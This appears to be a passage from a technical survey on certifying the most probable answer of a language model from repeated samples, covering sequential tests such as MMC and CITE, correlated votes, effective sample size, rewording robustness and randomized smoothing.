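Hung and Fithian prove that a simpler test works even if the user doesn't know the margin or the number of possible answers. The user draws a fixed number of samples and keeps only the votes for the leader and the runner-up. If these two answers were equally probable, each of those votes would be like a fair coin toss. The user computes the chance that fair tosses would give the leader at least as many votes as it received, doubles that chance, and certifies the leader if the result is at most ε.

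Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214 and eleven other options shared the rest. Treating the poll as a simple random sample, they test whether Trump's 276 of the top two's 490 votes could have come from an even split. The p-value is 0.006, low enough to certify Trump as the leader at the 5% level. For Henry's trip, nine answers of 25 and one of 40 give a p-value of 2 × 11/1,024, or 2.1%, the same figure as for the small certificate with the answer chosen after sampling. A split of 6, 3 and 1 gives 51%, and a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives 12.5%, so neither leading answer can be certified at the 5% level.

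The test does not need to become stricter as the number of possible answers grows, even though each wrong answer has a chance to win by luck. Hung and Fithian show that, whichever wrong answer wins, the test certifies it with probability at most ε. Only one answer can win a given vote, so the overall error is an average of these probabilities rather than their sum, and it cannot exceed ε. The winner needs to be tested only against the runner-up, because the evidence against every answer with fewer votes is at least as strong.

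The test also adapts to the split of votes. Gupta and Nagel's 1967 method requires a fixed lead that depends only on n, k and ε, so it has to be large enough for the worst case, in which two answers share all the votes. Hung and Fithian compare the two methods on a poll of 50 people in which one candidate has 30% support and nine others share the rest equally. Their test identifies the favourite about 30% of the time, and the older method about 10%.

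Because the user does not know the margin, the test sometimes fails to certify the leader even when it is the favoured answer. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and 185 samples, it certifies the favoured answer in about 85% of runs, by a normal approximation. The 37-vote threshold does so in only about half, since 37 votes is the expected lead. A user who gets no certificate cannot draw 50 more samples and repeat the test at the same level without raising the chance of a false certificate. Repeated checking requires a sequential test, which controls the error across all attempts.

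## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A user who must choose n in advance has to guess how hard the question is. If the model answers 25 every time, Hung and Fithian's test certifies that answer at the 5% level after six draws. If its answers are split between 25 and 40, hundreds of draws may be too few. Checking the votes after each draw and stopping once they are decisive would save samples on easy questions.

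### How repeated checking inflates the error

Suppose the answers 25 and 40 each have probability one half. Neither is the single most probable answer, so any certificate is false. A user applies the fixed-sample test at the 5% level after every draw and stops the first time it passes. It passes if the first six answers match, and later at splits such as 8 to 1, 10 to 2 and 12 to 3. The chance that it passes is 5.5% within ten draws, 10.7% within 20 and 13.4% within 30. With no limit on the number of draws, the chance is 100%, because random fluctuations in the lead eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n, where n is the number of draws.

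Each check on its own stays within its 5% error rate, but every draw gives the user another chance of a lucky result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) describes the same habit in the sciences, which the statistician Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The paper cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

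Dividing the 5% equally among a planned number of checks would restore the bound, but with 100 checks, each would have to pass at 0.05%, and the user could not run a 101st.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Anytime-valid methods replace the repeated test with a running score that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each draw, stakes a fraction λ of the current money on 25 against 40. If the model answers 25, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ. If it answers 40, the factor is 1 − λ, and any other answer leaves the money unchanged. After N₂₅ votes for 25 and N₄₀ votes for 40, the gambler has

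(1 + λ)^N₂₅ × (1 − λ)^N₄₀

On average, one draw multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(p₂₅ − p₄₀), where p₂₅ and p₄₀ are the model's true probabilities for the two answers. If 25 is no more probable than 40, this factor is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain money whatever the choice of λ. A large amount of money is therefore evidence that 25 is more probable. Statisticians call the running amount an e-process. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis being tested is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops.

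Ville's inequality (1939) turns the score into a test. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so for α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Quitting cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected final sum is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected sum, and no other case could offset them because the gambler's money is never negative.

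The inequality applies to the highest value the score ever reaches, so the user can check the score after every draw. However, the same votes give somewhat weaker evidence than in the fixed-sample calculation. With λ = 0.5, nine votes for 25 and one for 40 give a final score of 1.5⁹ × 0.5 = 19.2, just short of the 20 needed to stop. The fixed-sample calculation gave an error bound of 1.1% for these votes, provided the user had named 25 in advance. The order of the votes also matters. If the first eight answers are all 25, the score reaches 25.6 and the user can stop there.

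The user can change λ during sampling, provided each stake is set before the answer it applies to is drawn. In the long run, the score grows fastest with λ = (p₂₅ − p₄₀)/(p₂₅ + p₄₀), which is about 0.56 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. With a stake of 0.9, the score would eventually shrink toward zero even though 25 is the more likely answer, because each 40 would remove nine tenths of it. Since the user doesn't know the probabilities, a common solution is to divide the initial unit among several values of λ and add up the results. With ten equal shares, the total is always at least a tenth of what the best of the ten values would have earned with the whole unit.

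Ota and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of draws any such method needs. For example, a model might answer 25, 40 or 45 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A procedure that is sure to certify 25 eventually, and that limits the chance of a false certification to 5% however long it runs, then needs at least 20.4 draws on average.

### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan apply these bets to whichever answer is currently ahead. Before each draw, their Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) identifies the leader A and the runner-up B from the votes so far, breaking ties by a fixed rule. It keeps two scores, both starting at 1, with stakes λ and κ between 0 and 1.

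| Next answer | Leader against runner-up | Leader against all others |
|---|---|---|
| A | multiply by 1 + λ | multiply by 1 + κ |
| B | multiply by 1 − λ | no change |
| Anything else | no change | multiply by 1 − κ |

After each draw, the procedure updates the vote counts and recomputes the scores A and B from them. It stops when both scores have reached 1/ε and returns the majority vote. If either claim is false, the score for that claim has at most probability ε of ever reaching 1/ε. Because a false certificate requires both scores to reach 1/ε, each can use the full error limit ε.

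The possible answers don't need to be listed, because the comparison with all others includes answers that have never appeared. Leaving the runner-up, B, out of that group makes the test easier to pass. For example, if the leader has probability 0.4, B has 0.3 and the rest share 0.3, the leader is more probable than B and more probable than the rest combined, even though it has no absolute majority. A more general version compares the leader with several runners-up separately and pools only the remaining answers.

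Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give a rough formula for the number of draws needed for the comparison with the runner-up, about 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε). For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this gives 120. The Chernoff bound, which requires knowing the probabilities in advance, gave 117. However, the formula assumes that the stake is close to optimal from the start.

Some ways of choosing the stakes break the guarantee. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan compared three methods on simulated votes. The one that stopped earliest recalculates the stake from the latest counts and applies it to all earlier votes too, which amounts to betting on results that are already known. With two tied answers and each count starting at one, its average leader-against-runner-up score after two draws is about 1.17, above the limit of 1 for an e-process. Ville's inequality therefore does not cover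 this method, though it does cover the version that applies each new stake only to the next vote.

### When the leader changes

The theorem behind MMC's first score concerns the hypothesis that, at every draw, the current leader is no more probable than the current runner-up. If the same two answers stay in first and second place throughout, this is exactly the error the user wants to rule out. But if 25 is the most probable answer and leads for a while before 40 overtakes it, the hypothesis is false, because the leader was more probable than the runner-up in the early draws. The theorem then places no limit on the chance that MMC later certifies 40.

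Ota and colleagues identified this gap. It matters because the scores are not reset when the leader changes, so the certificate for 40 can include winnings from bets on 25. With only two possible answers and a fixed λ, the carried-over score does no harm, since it never exceeds the score of a gambler who backed the current leader from the first draw. With three or more answers, this guarantee does not hold. A rival may collect many votes while in third place, and those votes never count against the leader in the first test, even after the rival moves up to second.

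Ota and colleagues describe a repair that keeps separate scores for each combination of leader and runner-up, updates them only while that combination is in place, and divides ε among the combinations. The repair requires much stronger evidence. Ten possible answers form 90 ordered pairs, so dividing ε equally would raise the threshold at ε = 0.05 from 20 to 1,800. In their simulations of the original procedure at that ε, the rate of certifying one designated wrong answer never exceeded 1.4%. The simulations therefore gave no sign of frequent errors of that kind, but a certificate requires a proof, and the original theorem doesn't cover cases where the leader has changed.

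### How many samples the certificate saved

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan ran MMC on the MATH-500 competition problems with two Qwen2.5-Math models, and limited the number of samples per problem. The table gives the average number of samples used.

| Maximum | 7B model, ε = 0.1 | 7B model, ε = 0.4 | 1.5B model, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 45.6 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 86.5 |

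Early stopping saved the larger model only 3% of its samples when the maximum was ten, and about a quarter when it was 100. Accuracy hardly changed. At ε = 0.1 and a maximum of 100, the larger model's majority vote was right on 62.2% of problems with or without early stopping. Further training that concentrates the models' answers reduced the averages in the last row at ε = 0.1 to 67.2 for the larger model and 61.2 for the smaller.

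Stopping early can save only a little when the maximum number of draws is small. A single vote can at most double a score, so at ε = 0.1, where the threshold is 10, reaching it takes at least four draws even if the model always gives the same answer, and more with realistic stakes. More surprisingly, raising ε to 0.4, which tolerates false certification in two runs out of five, also saved little. This is probably because most draws go to problems on which the scores reach neither threshold, so sampling continues to the maximum.

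On those problems MMC returns the majority vote without a certificate, along with an estimate of the probability that it is the favoured answer. To compute this estimate, MMC models the leader's unknown share against each rival group with a Beta distribution. The estimate is an approximation with no proven bound on its error.

### CITE: a target fixed in advance

CITE (Certification by Intersection-union Testing with E-processes) avoids the problem of a changing leader by requiring the user to name the target answer before sampling. Ota and colleagues then divide the error limit ε equally among three ways the procedure could go wrong.

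One part is the bet already described, placed on the target against each rival. For a rival a, the score is (1 + λ)^N_target × (1 − λ)^N_a, and it must reach 3/ε. The score falls as a rival gets more votes, so a target that passes against the current runner-up also passes against every other answer seen so far. As with Hung and Fithian's test, the threshold does not rise with the number of rivals. This is because if the target is not the favourite, some other answer is at least as probable, and the target can be falsely certified only if it passes against that answer.

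That argument fails if the more probable answer has not yet appeared. CITE therefore calculates the highest probability that an unseen answer could plausibly have. An answer with probability u is absent from t independent draws with probability (1 − u)^t. The bound, U, is the smallest u for which

(1 − u)^t / u ≤ ε/3

Dividing by u accounts for the unknown number of possible answers. In effect, it gives each answer an error allowance of ε/3 times its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the allowances add up to ε/3, even if there are infinitely many possible answers.

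The remaining part is a lower bound, L, on the target's own probability, which comes from a separate bet against each candidate value q. Each vote for the target multiplies the score for q by 1 + λ(1 − q), and each vote for anything else multiplies it by 1 − λq. If the target's true probability is q or less, the score is not expected to grow, so CITE rejects q when its score reaches 3/ε. L is the largest value rejected. CITE certifies the target as soon as the score against the runner-up reaches 3/ε and L is greater than U. The second condition means that no unseen answer can be as probable as the target.

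### Twelve votes to one

Suppose the user names 25 and sets ε = 0.05, and the first 13 draws give twelve votes for 25 and one for 40. The threshold for each bet is 3/0.05 = 60. With a single stake of λ = 0.5, the score against 40 is 1.5¹² × 0.5 = 64.9, which exceeds 60, so this part passes.

For unseen answers, t = 13 gives U ≈ 0.33. Whether CITE certifies 25 now depends on λ, the stake in the bet on the target's own probability. With λ = 0.5 again, the votes reject values of that probability only up to about 0.17. This is below 0.33, so CITE cannot certify 25 yet, although 25 leads by twelve votes to one. With λ = 1, the same votes reject values up to 0.51, so CITE certifies 25.

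The user can divide the initial unit between the two stakes beforehand, but is not allowed to try both and keep the better result. With the unit divided, the combined score against q = 0.33 is about 171, far above 60, which is still enough for the certificate.

Certifying the stronger claim that the target has more than half the probability can take fewer votes. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe test this claim by betting on the target against all other answers together. The test requires only one score, with a threshold of 20, and unseen answers need no separate treatment because they count among the others. With λ = 0.5, ten votes to one give a score of 28.8, which is enough. However, the test can almost never certify a favourite with less than half the probability.

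### Choosing the target

A user who doesn't know which answer to name can choose the target from a separate pilot sample and use only later draws as evidence, as Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe do. If the model gives 25 with probability 0.7, 40 with 0.2 and 45 with 0.1, then 25 is strictly the most common answer in 84% of five-draw pilots. If the pilot picks the wrong target, the guarantee still holds, because CITE certifies a wrong target with probability at most ε. The later draws will usually be wasted, though, because CITE otherwise keeps sampling until the user gives up.

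Ota and colleagues suggest that CITE could be extended to certify whichever answer is ahead. This would require correcting for changes in which answer leads, and they leave open whether CITE would remain as fast.

### When wrong answers are widely scattered

MMC and CITE differ most when the favourite answer is much more probable than any single rival but less probable than the minor answers combined. Ota and colleagues simulated a model with 1,000 possible answers in which the favourite has probability 0.35, the runner-up 0.20 and the other 998 answers share 0.45. MMC's comparison of the favourite with all others then tests a false claim, so more sampling does not help. MMC certified the favourite in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 draws. CITE certified it in 54% of runs within 256 draws, 93% within 512 and all runs within 1,024, after 259 draws on average.

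In another simulation, the favourite has probability 0.24, the runner-up 0.025 and the remaining answers together 0.735. The two-score version of MMC should therefore certify in at most 5% of runs, but the MMC baseline certified in every run within 1,024 draws. The baseline may have differed from the two-score version. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about the procedure described above.

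Allowing CITE to stop at any time also makes it less likely to certify an answer when there are few draws. In the first simulation, a fixed-sample test by Kim and Ramdas certified the favourite in 27% of runs with 64 draws, compared with 5% for CITE. With 512 draws, the rates were 96% and 93%. When Ota and colleagues gave CITE a wrong target, it issued no false certificates in any of the five simulated settings.

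CITE's average number of draws also has a proven upper limit that doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. One term of this limit grows as 1/δ², where δ is the margin, and reflects the draws needed to separate the target from the runner-up. The other grows as 1/p, where p is the target's probability, and reflects the draws needed to rule out unseen rivals. Some draws for ruling out unseen rivals are unavoidable, because a model that gives the target with probability 0.24 looks much like one that gives it with probability 0.12 and has a rival, also at 0.12, that has not yet appeared. At ε = 0.05, any procedure with the same guarantee needs on average at least 18 draws for some models whose target has probability 0.24, and at least 72 for some whose target has probability 0.06.

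To test on real answers, Ota and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per question from two open models and resampled them 500 times. The questions came from the 2026 AIME, from ten science olympiad problems in FrontierScience, and from 72 emergency-room cases in ER-REASON, where the model chooses an urgency level and a destination for the patient. The table shows the share of runs certified within 1,024 draws at ε = 0.05, with the average number of draws, for certified runs only, in brackets.

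| Model and benchmark | CITE | MMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, AIME | 94% (114) | 80% (58) |
| Qwen3-30B, FrontierScience | 56% (436) | 28% (139) |
| Qwen3-30B, ER-REASON | 100% (12) | 100% (9) |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 83% (177) | 55% (91) |
| gpt-oss-20b, FrontierScience | 48% (495) | 20% (24) |
| gpt-oss-20b, ER-REASON | 92% (128) | 86% (111) |

CITE's advantage is largest on FrontierScience, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem. On the emergency-room cases, where the answers are concentrated, the two methods are close. MMC's averages are lower partly because it certifies only the easier questions, but it is also faster when the model is unanimous, stopping after seven draws rather than CITE's nine.

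The comparison favours CITE in one respect, because its target was the most frequent of the 1,000 stored answers, which a real user would have to guess or find with a pilot. When the target was the second most frequent answer, every method in the study had a false certification rate of at most 5.2% on individual questions, within sampling error of the 5% limit.

On AIME problem 30, every stored answer from Qwen3-30B was 243, and CITE certified that answer after nine draws. The certificate is sound, but the correct answer is 393, so the certified answer is a systematic error. The prompt included an instruction to solve the problem in under 100 tokens.

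### Certifying a weighted vote

Ota and colleagues extend CITE to votes that carry a confidence weight W between 0 and 1. They multiply the stake in each bet by the weight, so a vote for the target multiplies the score by 1 + λW and a vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λW. The procedure must now check every answer seen so far, because a rival with fewer votes than the runner-up may have more weight.

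The weighted procedure also certifies a different property, that the target has the largest average weight per draw. Suppose 25 has probability 0.6 and an average weight of 0.5 when drawn, while 40 has probability 0.4 and an average weight of 0.9 when drawn. Their average weights per draw are 0.30 and 0.36, so the procedure can certify 40 even though 25 is more probable.

Weights speed up certification only if they widen the gap between the target and its rivals. In one simulation where weights fell steeply from the most probable answer to the less probable ones, the average number of draws dropped from 235 to 48. With real models, Ota and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the text of its final answer as the weight. This made almost no difference on AIME, and with gpt-oss-20b on FrontierScience it lowered the share certified within 512 draws from 38% to 24%.

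### Earlier stopping rules

Adaptive stopping predates both certificates. As Ota and colleagues summarize them, Adaptive-Consistency (2023) stops when a posterior probability computed from the votes indicates enough agreement, and Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) stops when a window of recent answers shows little variation. Both aim to use fewer samples for majority voting without losing accuracy, and neither limits the rate of false certification.

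Simple versions of both ideas show how large that rate can be. Suppose a rule starts by treating every split between the two leading answers as equally likely, and stops once the leader has a 95% posterior probability of being the more probable answer. If the first four answers match, that probability is 96.9% and the rule stops. When the two answers are equally probable, the rule stops at the fourth draw 12.5% of the time, and within 20 draws 33% of the time. A rule that checks successive blocks of five answers and stops at the first unanimous block would stop within 40 draws in 40% of runs on the same question.

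The posterior calculation is correct if the prior matches how such splits are distributed over questions. Ramdas and colleagues note that planned peeking does not affect inference from a prior that reflects genuine beliefs, and that problems arise when the prior is chosen by default or for convenience. A user who only wants a vote that takes fewer draws may accept that risk. On a unanimous question, the posterior rule stops after four draws, MMC after seven and CITE after nine, so avoiding the risk takes three to five extra draws.

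## Samples that are not independent

The certificates for the favoured answer assume independent votes. Ten separate requests about Henry's trip can meet this assumption, but ten continuations of one opening passage do not. A user might also pool votes from many different questions to find out how consistent the model is on that kind of problem, but those votes are not independent either.

### Fresh requests, shared openings and pooled questions

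Samples from separate requests come closest to independence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on stored answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model that had attempted each MATH-500 problem 256 times in each of five sessions. A shared influence within a session would have made a problem's success rate vary between sessions by more than chance. The rate varied by hardly more than chance, and the estimated correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.0007. A provider's service can still break independence, for example through caching or shared randomness (Nowak, 2025, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*). If a service stores its first reply and returns it to every identical request, ten requests provide only one sample.

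Independent samples can still look very similar. *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026) sampled 40 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. For 125 of the problems, all 40 solutions began with the same 32 tokens. Those solutions are still independent, because the model generated each opening separately. If it nearly always starts a problem that way, its distribution of answers to that problem already reflects that tendency.

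Continuations of one stored passage are not independent samples of the whole solution, because the model generated that passage only once. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut solutions short and had the model finish them again. Wrong answers recurred more often when more of the solution was kept. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a wrong answer came back 42.6% of the time when they kept the first 75% of the solution, and 17.1% of the time when they kept the first 25%.

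Some passages also lead to much less stable answers than others. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) sampled four continuations from each of 379 partial solutions at which a small DeepSeek model already had the correct answer. All four kept the answer in 348 cases. But in the 12 cases where the original solution ended wrong, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept it, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. Part of this difference comes from the problems themselves, since the losses were concentrated in a few of them.

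Pooling votes over questions creates correlation even if every request is fresh. A correct answer suggests that the question is easy, so the next answer to it is more likely to be correct too. In Llama data, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 after pooling the problems, compared with 0.0007 for repeated attempts at a fixed problem.

### A hidden state behind each batch

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe use the same statistical model for shared passages and pooled questions. Votes come in batches, and each batch has a hidden state Z, drawn at random once. For a shared passage, Z is the passage and the batch contains its continuations. For pooled questions, Z is the question and the batch contains the votes on it. Given Z, the votes in a batch are independent.

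Each vote scores +1 if it gives a target answer named beforehand and −1 if it gives anything else. If the target has probability p(Z) within a batch, the expected score there is μ(Z) = 2p(Z) − 1, which is positive when the target has more than half the probability. The average of μ(Z) over all possible batches is θ. The scores vary for two reasons. The expected score μ(Z) differs from batch to batch, with variance σ_B², and individual votes vary around it, with average variance σ_W². The correlation between two votes in the same batch is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between batches:

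ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

Suppose the model opens its answer about Henry's trip with one of two passages. With probability 0.4 it mentions both stops, and then 90% of continuations end in 25 and 10% in 40. With probability 0.6 it leaves out the second stop, and then 10% end in 25 and 90% in 40. With 25 as the target, μ is 0.8 for the first passage and −0.8 for the second, so θ is −0.16, which corresponds to an overall probability of 0.42 for 25. The variance between passages is 0.614 and the variance within them is 0.36, so ρ is 0.63.

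### The effective sample size

Correlated votes give a less precise estimate of θ than the same number of independent ones. Let σ² = σ_B² + σ_W² be the variance of a single score. The variance of a sum of n scores is the sum of their n variances, each σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different scores, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m is

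n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective sample size. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for people interviewed in the same household, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes among reasoning paths. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured a correlation of ρ = 0.48 on AIME. At that value, two votes on one question are equivalent to 1.35 independent votes, five to 1.71 and twenty to 1.98. No number of votes is equivalent to more than 2.1. For Henry's trip, ten continuations of one passage are equivalent to about 1.5 fresh answers.

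Other measurements give similar figures. Bay and Yearick found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 in logs with 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, so the 10,000 samples were only as informative as about two independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven open models judge ten times whether a response matched a reference answer. On the main part of their benchmark, the ten judgments were as informative as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The formula also applies to votes from different models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses it for a panel of nine.

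Zhang and Martinez measured correlation in ratings pooled across items, and they present the result as evidence that repeated judgments are not independent. Their own statistical model treats the ratings of an item as independent once that item's probability of a "yes" is fixed, so the result does not contradict the correlation of 0.0007 for fresh attempts.

The effective sample size matters only for estimating the average over batches. If the user wants to know which answer the model gives most often to one fixed question, twenty fresh votes on that question count as twenty independent votes.

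### The realized claim and the population claim

When ρ is above zero, "25 is favoured", in the stricter sense of having more than half the probability, can mean two things. The realized claim is that 25 is favoured given the passage or question actually drawn (μ(Z) > 0). The population claim is that 25 is favoured on average over all the passages or questions that could have been drawn (θ > 0). If ρ is zero, μ(Z) is the same for every batch, so the two claims are equivalent.

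In the example with two passages, a user who happens to continue the passage with both stops can truthfully certify the realized claim for 25. The population claim for 25 is still false, because the model's most likely answer to the question is 40, with probability 0.58.

The usual e-process, the running score from a series of bets, controls errors for the realized claim only. Suppose the user bets on 25 against all other answers with a stake of λ = 0.5. Once the passage is fixed, each vote multiplies the score by 1 + 0.5μ(Z) on average. If the realized claim is false, this factor is at most 1, so the score reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. This bound holds for every passage, and the user does not need to know ρ.

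For the population claim, the argument fails after the first vote. Before any votes, the expected factor is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.16) = 0.92, so the bet is unfavourable, as it should be. But if the first continuation ends in 25, the probability that the passage mentions both stops rises from 40% to 86%. The expected factor for the next vote is then 1.29, so the bet is favourable even though the overall probability of 25 is only 0.42. After ten votes the expected score is 11.6, whereas an e-process for the population claim would have an expected score of at most 1.

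In the 40% of runs that start with the passage mentioning both stops, the score eventually passes 20. A user who reads the certificate as a claim about the population would therefore certify a false claim at least 40% of the time, even though the nominal error limit is 5%. Sampling more continuations of the same passage moves the error rate toward 40% or higher.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe confirmed this in a simulation with ρ = 0.09, where the population claim was false but the target was favoured in 37% of batches. The single-batch test certified the target in 32% of runs, but in only 0.5% of the runs where the realized claim was false.

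All of this requires the votes in a batch to be independent once Z is fixed. If a model sees its earlier answers in the same conversation, each vote can depend directly on the previous ones, even after fixing one hidden state at the start. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe leave such cases open.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM8K and AIME

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe drew 30 answers per question from Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 1 to find out whether the two claims differ in practice. They used the first 10 as a pilot to choose the target and the other 20 to test it.

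| | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 150 |
| Correlation ρ (95% interval) | 0.435 (0.208 to 0.619) | 0.480 (0.405 to 0.544) |
| Average score θ | +0.96 | −0.15 |
| Target's average probability | 0.98 | 0.425 |
| Questions where the target won more than half the test votes | 99% | 33% |

The similar correlations have different consequences. On GSM8K the model's samples all agreed on 283 of the 300 questions, so both claims hold for almost every question, and confusing them would rarely matter. The correlation is still high because a few exceptional questions account for much of the small variation.

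The per-question test certified 36 of the AIME questions (24%), mostly ones on which the model was consistent. It certified all 26 questions with pilot agreement above 0.9 and none of the 60 with pilot agreement of 0.3 or less.

The 24% is the share of questions certified (36 of 150), not the rate of false certificates. Each certificate makes a claim about one question, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on the other 149. A certificate can be false only on a question where the target has at most half the probability, and on each such question the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%. In the test votes, the target failed to win a majority on 101 questions, and the test certified none of them. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same 20 votes determined both the certificate and the majority.

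The 24% also does not measure how often a test of the population claim would give the wrong answer. Measuring that would require repeating the whole experiment many times in a setting where the population claim is known to be false, as in the simulation.

The AIME average may also understate the model's consistency. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe limited each response to 1,024 tokens and, if it stated no explicit answer, took the last integer in the text. A solution cut off halfway could then count as a vote for the last integer it contained.

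### Testing across questions

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe certify the population claim by betting on whole questions instead of single votes. They draw questions independently from the task. For each question, they choose a target from a fresh pilot, compute U, the average score of the question's test votes, and multiply the running score by 1 + λU. The expected value of U is θ for every newly drawn question, so the expected factor is 1 + λθ, which is at most 1 if the population claim is false. Earlier questions give no information about the difficulty of the next one, so the bet cannot become favourable as it did with continuations of one passage.

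In the simulation, this test falsely certified the population claim in 3.3% of runs when θ was exactly zero, the hardest case. On AIME, it certified nothing in any of the question samples that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe redrew from their data. On a task as easy as GSM8K, it could finish after eight questions at λ = 0.5 if every question scored 0.96. The certificate covers the average over the source of the questions, not any particular question.

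When votes on a single question share passages, the remedy is to draw a new passage for every vote. The votes are then independent, so the certificates for independent votes apply unchanged.

### One sample per question

With a total of N test votes and n votes per question, the variance of the estimated population average is

(nσ_B² + σ_W²) / N

The loss of precision from correlated votes grows with n, the number of votes per question, so a fixed number of votes gives the most precise estimate when each vote is on a different question. If votes on the same question have a correlation of ρ = 0.48, 20 votes on each of 150 questions are only as precise as about 296 independent votes, while one vote on each of 3,000 questions gives the full 3,000.

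Extra votes can pay off if each new question has a cost of its own, such as processing a long prompt. If a question costs c_q to set up and each vote costs c_v, the best number of votes per question is close to

√( (c_q / c_v) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

At ρ = 0.48, a second vote is worthwhile only if the cost of setting up a question (c_q) is more than about 1.8 times the cost of a vote (c_v). The pilot is part of the setup cost, so with ten pilot answers per question, as in the Haiku experiment, c_q is at least ten times c_v, and the best number of test votes is about three rather than one.

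Nowak reaches a different allocation because he estimates a different quantity, namely how often a new answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the model's most likely answer, averaged over questions. A single answer per question can't measure this, because there is no other answer to compare it with. His error bound is smallest when the number of questions and the number of answers per question both grow as the square root of the total number of calls. For 1,000 calls, the best split is about 20 questions with 50 answers each.

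## Agreement when the question is reworded or altered

To find out whether the model would still answer 25 if Henry's problem were changed, a user has to change the text, because no number of samples from the original prompt can show this.

### Which changes should leave the answer alone

Replacing "15 miles before the end" with "at mile 45" leaves the correct answer at 25. So does a spelling mistake, a different name for Henry or a new set of worked examples in the prompt. Changing 15 to 20 makes the correct answer 20, so a model that still answers 25 is wrong. Other changes require more care when comparing answers. Reordering multiple-choice options changes the correct letter but not the correct content. "Is 3691 a prime number?" and "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" ask for the same fact, but the right answers are "yes" and "no". Hiding words can leave a question with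 no right answer, as when "20 miles" is hidden in Henry's problem. Copies with hidden words are useful as noise in the proofs below, where the model isn't expected to get each one right.

Models often change their answers when a question is reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly because gains and losses largely cancelled out, but answers to many questions switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, averaged over models, 15 to 30% of questions received more than one answer across paraphrases.

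Such figures need a baseline, because a model's answers can differ even when the wording stays the same. If a model answers 25, 40 and 45 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples from the same wording differ 46% of the time. A mismatch between single answers to two wordings is evidence about the wording only if the model answers each one almost deterministically. Otherwise, it is better to sample each wording repeatedly and compare the most common answers.

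### Certifying rewordings one by one

The certificates for a single question also work for a fixed list of rewordings. The user names 25 as the target answer, tests it on each wording at the 5% level, and certifies that 25 is favoured under every wording only if all the tests pass. As with MMC's two scores, each test can use the full 5%, because a false certificate requires all of them to pass.

If the claim concerns a source of rewordings, such as a particular paraphrasing program, the user can draw a new rewording for every vote, as with shared passages. The earlier certificates then apply to the answer with the highest average probability across rewordings. That answer can still be improbable on some wordings. For example, if 25 has probability 0.9 on eight wordings out of ten and 0.1 on the other two, its average is 0.74, although another answer is more probable on those two.

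Neither method covers a particular wording that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing does, provided the change is small enough.

### Randomized smoothing

The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can make a classifier name the wrong object by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies and return the class with the most votes. This whole procedure forms a new "smoothed" classifier.

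Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the leading class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same class for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

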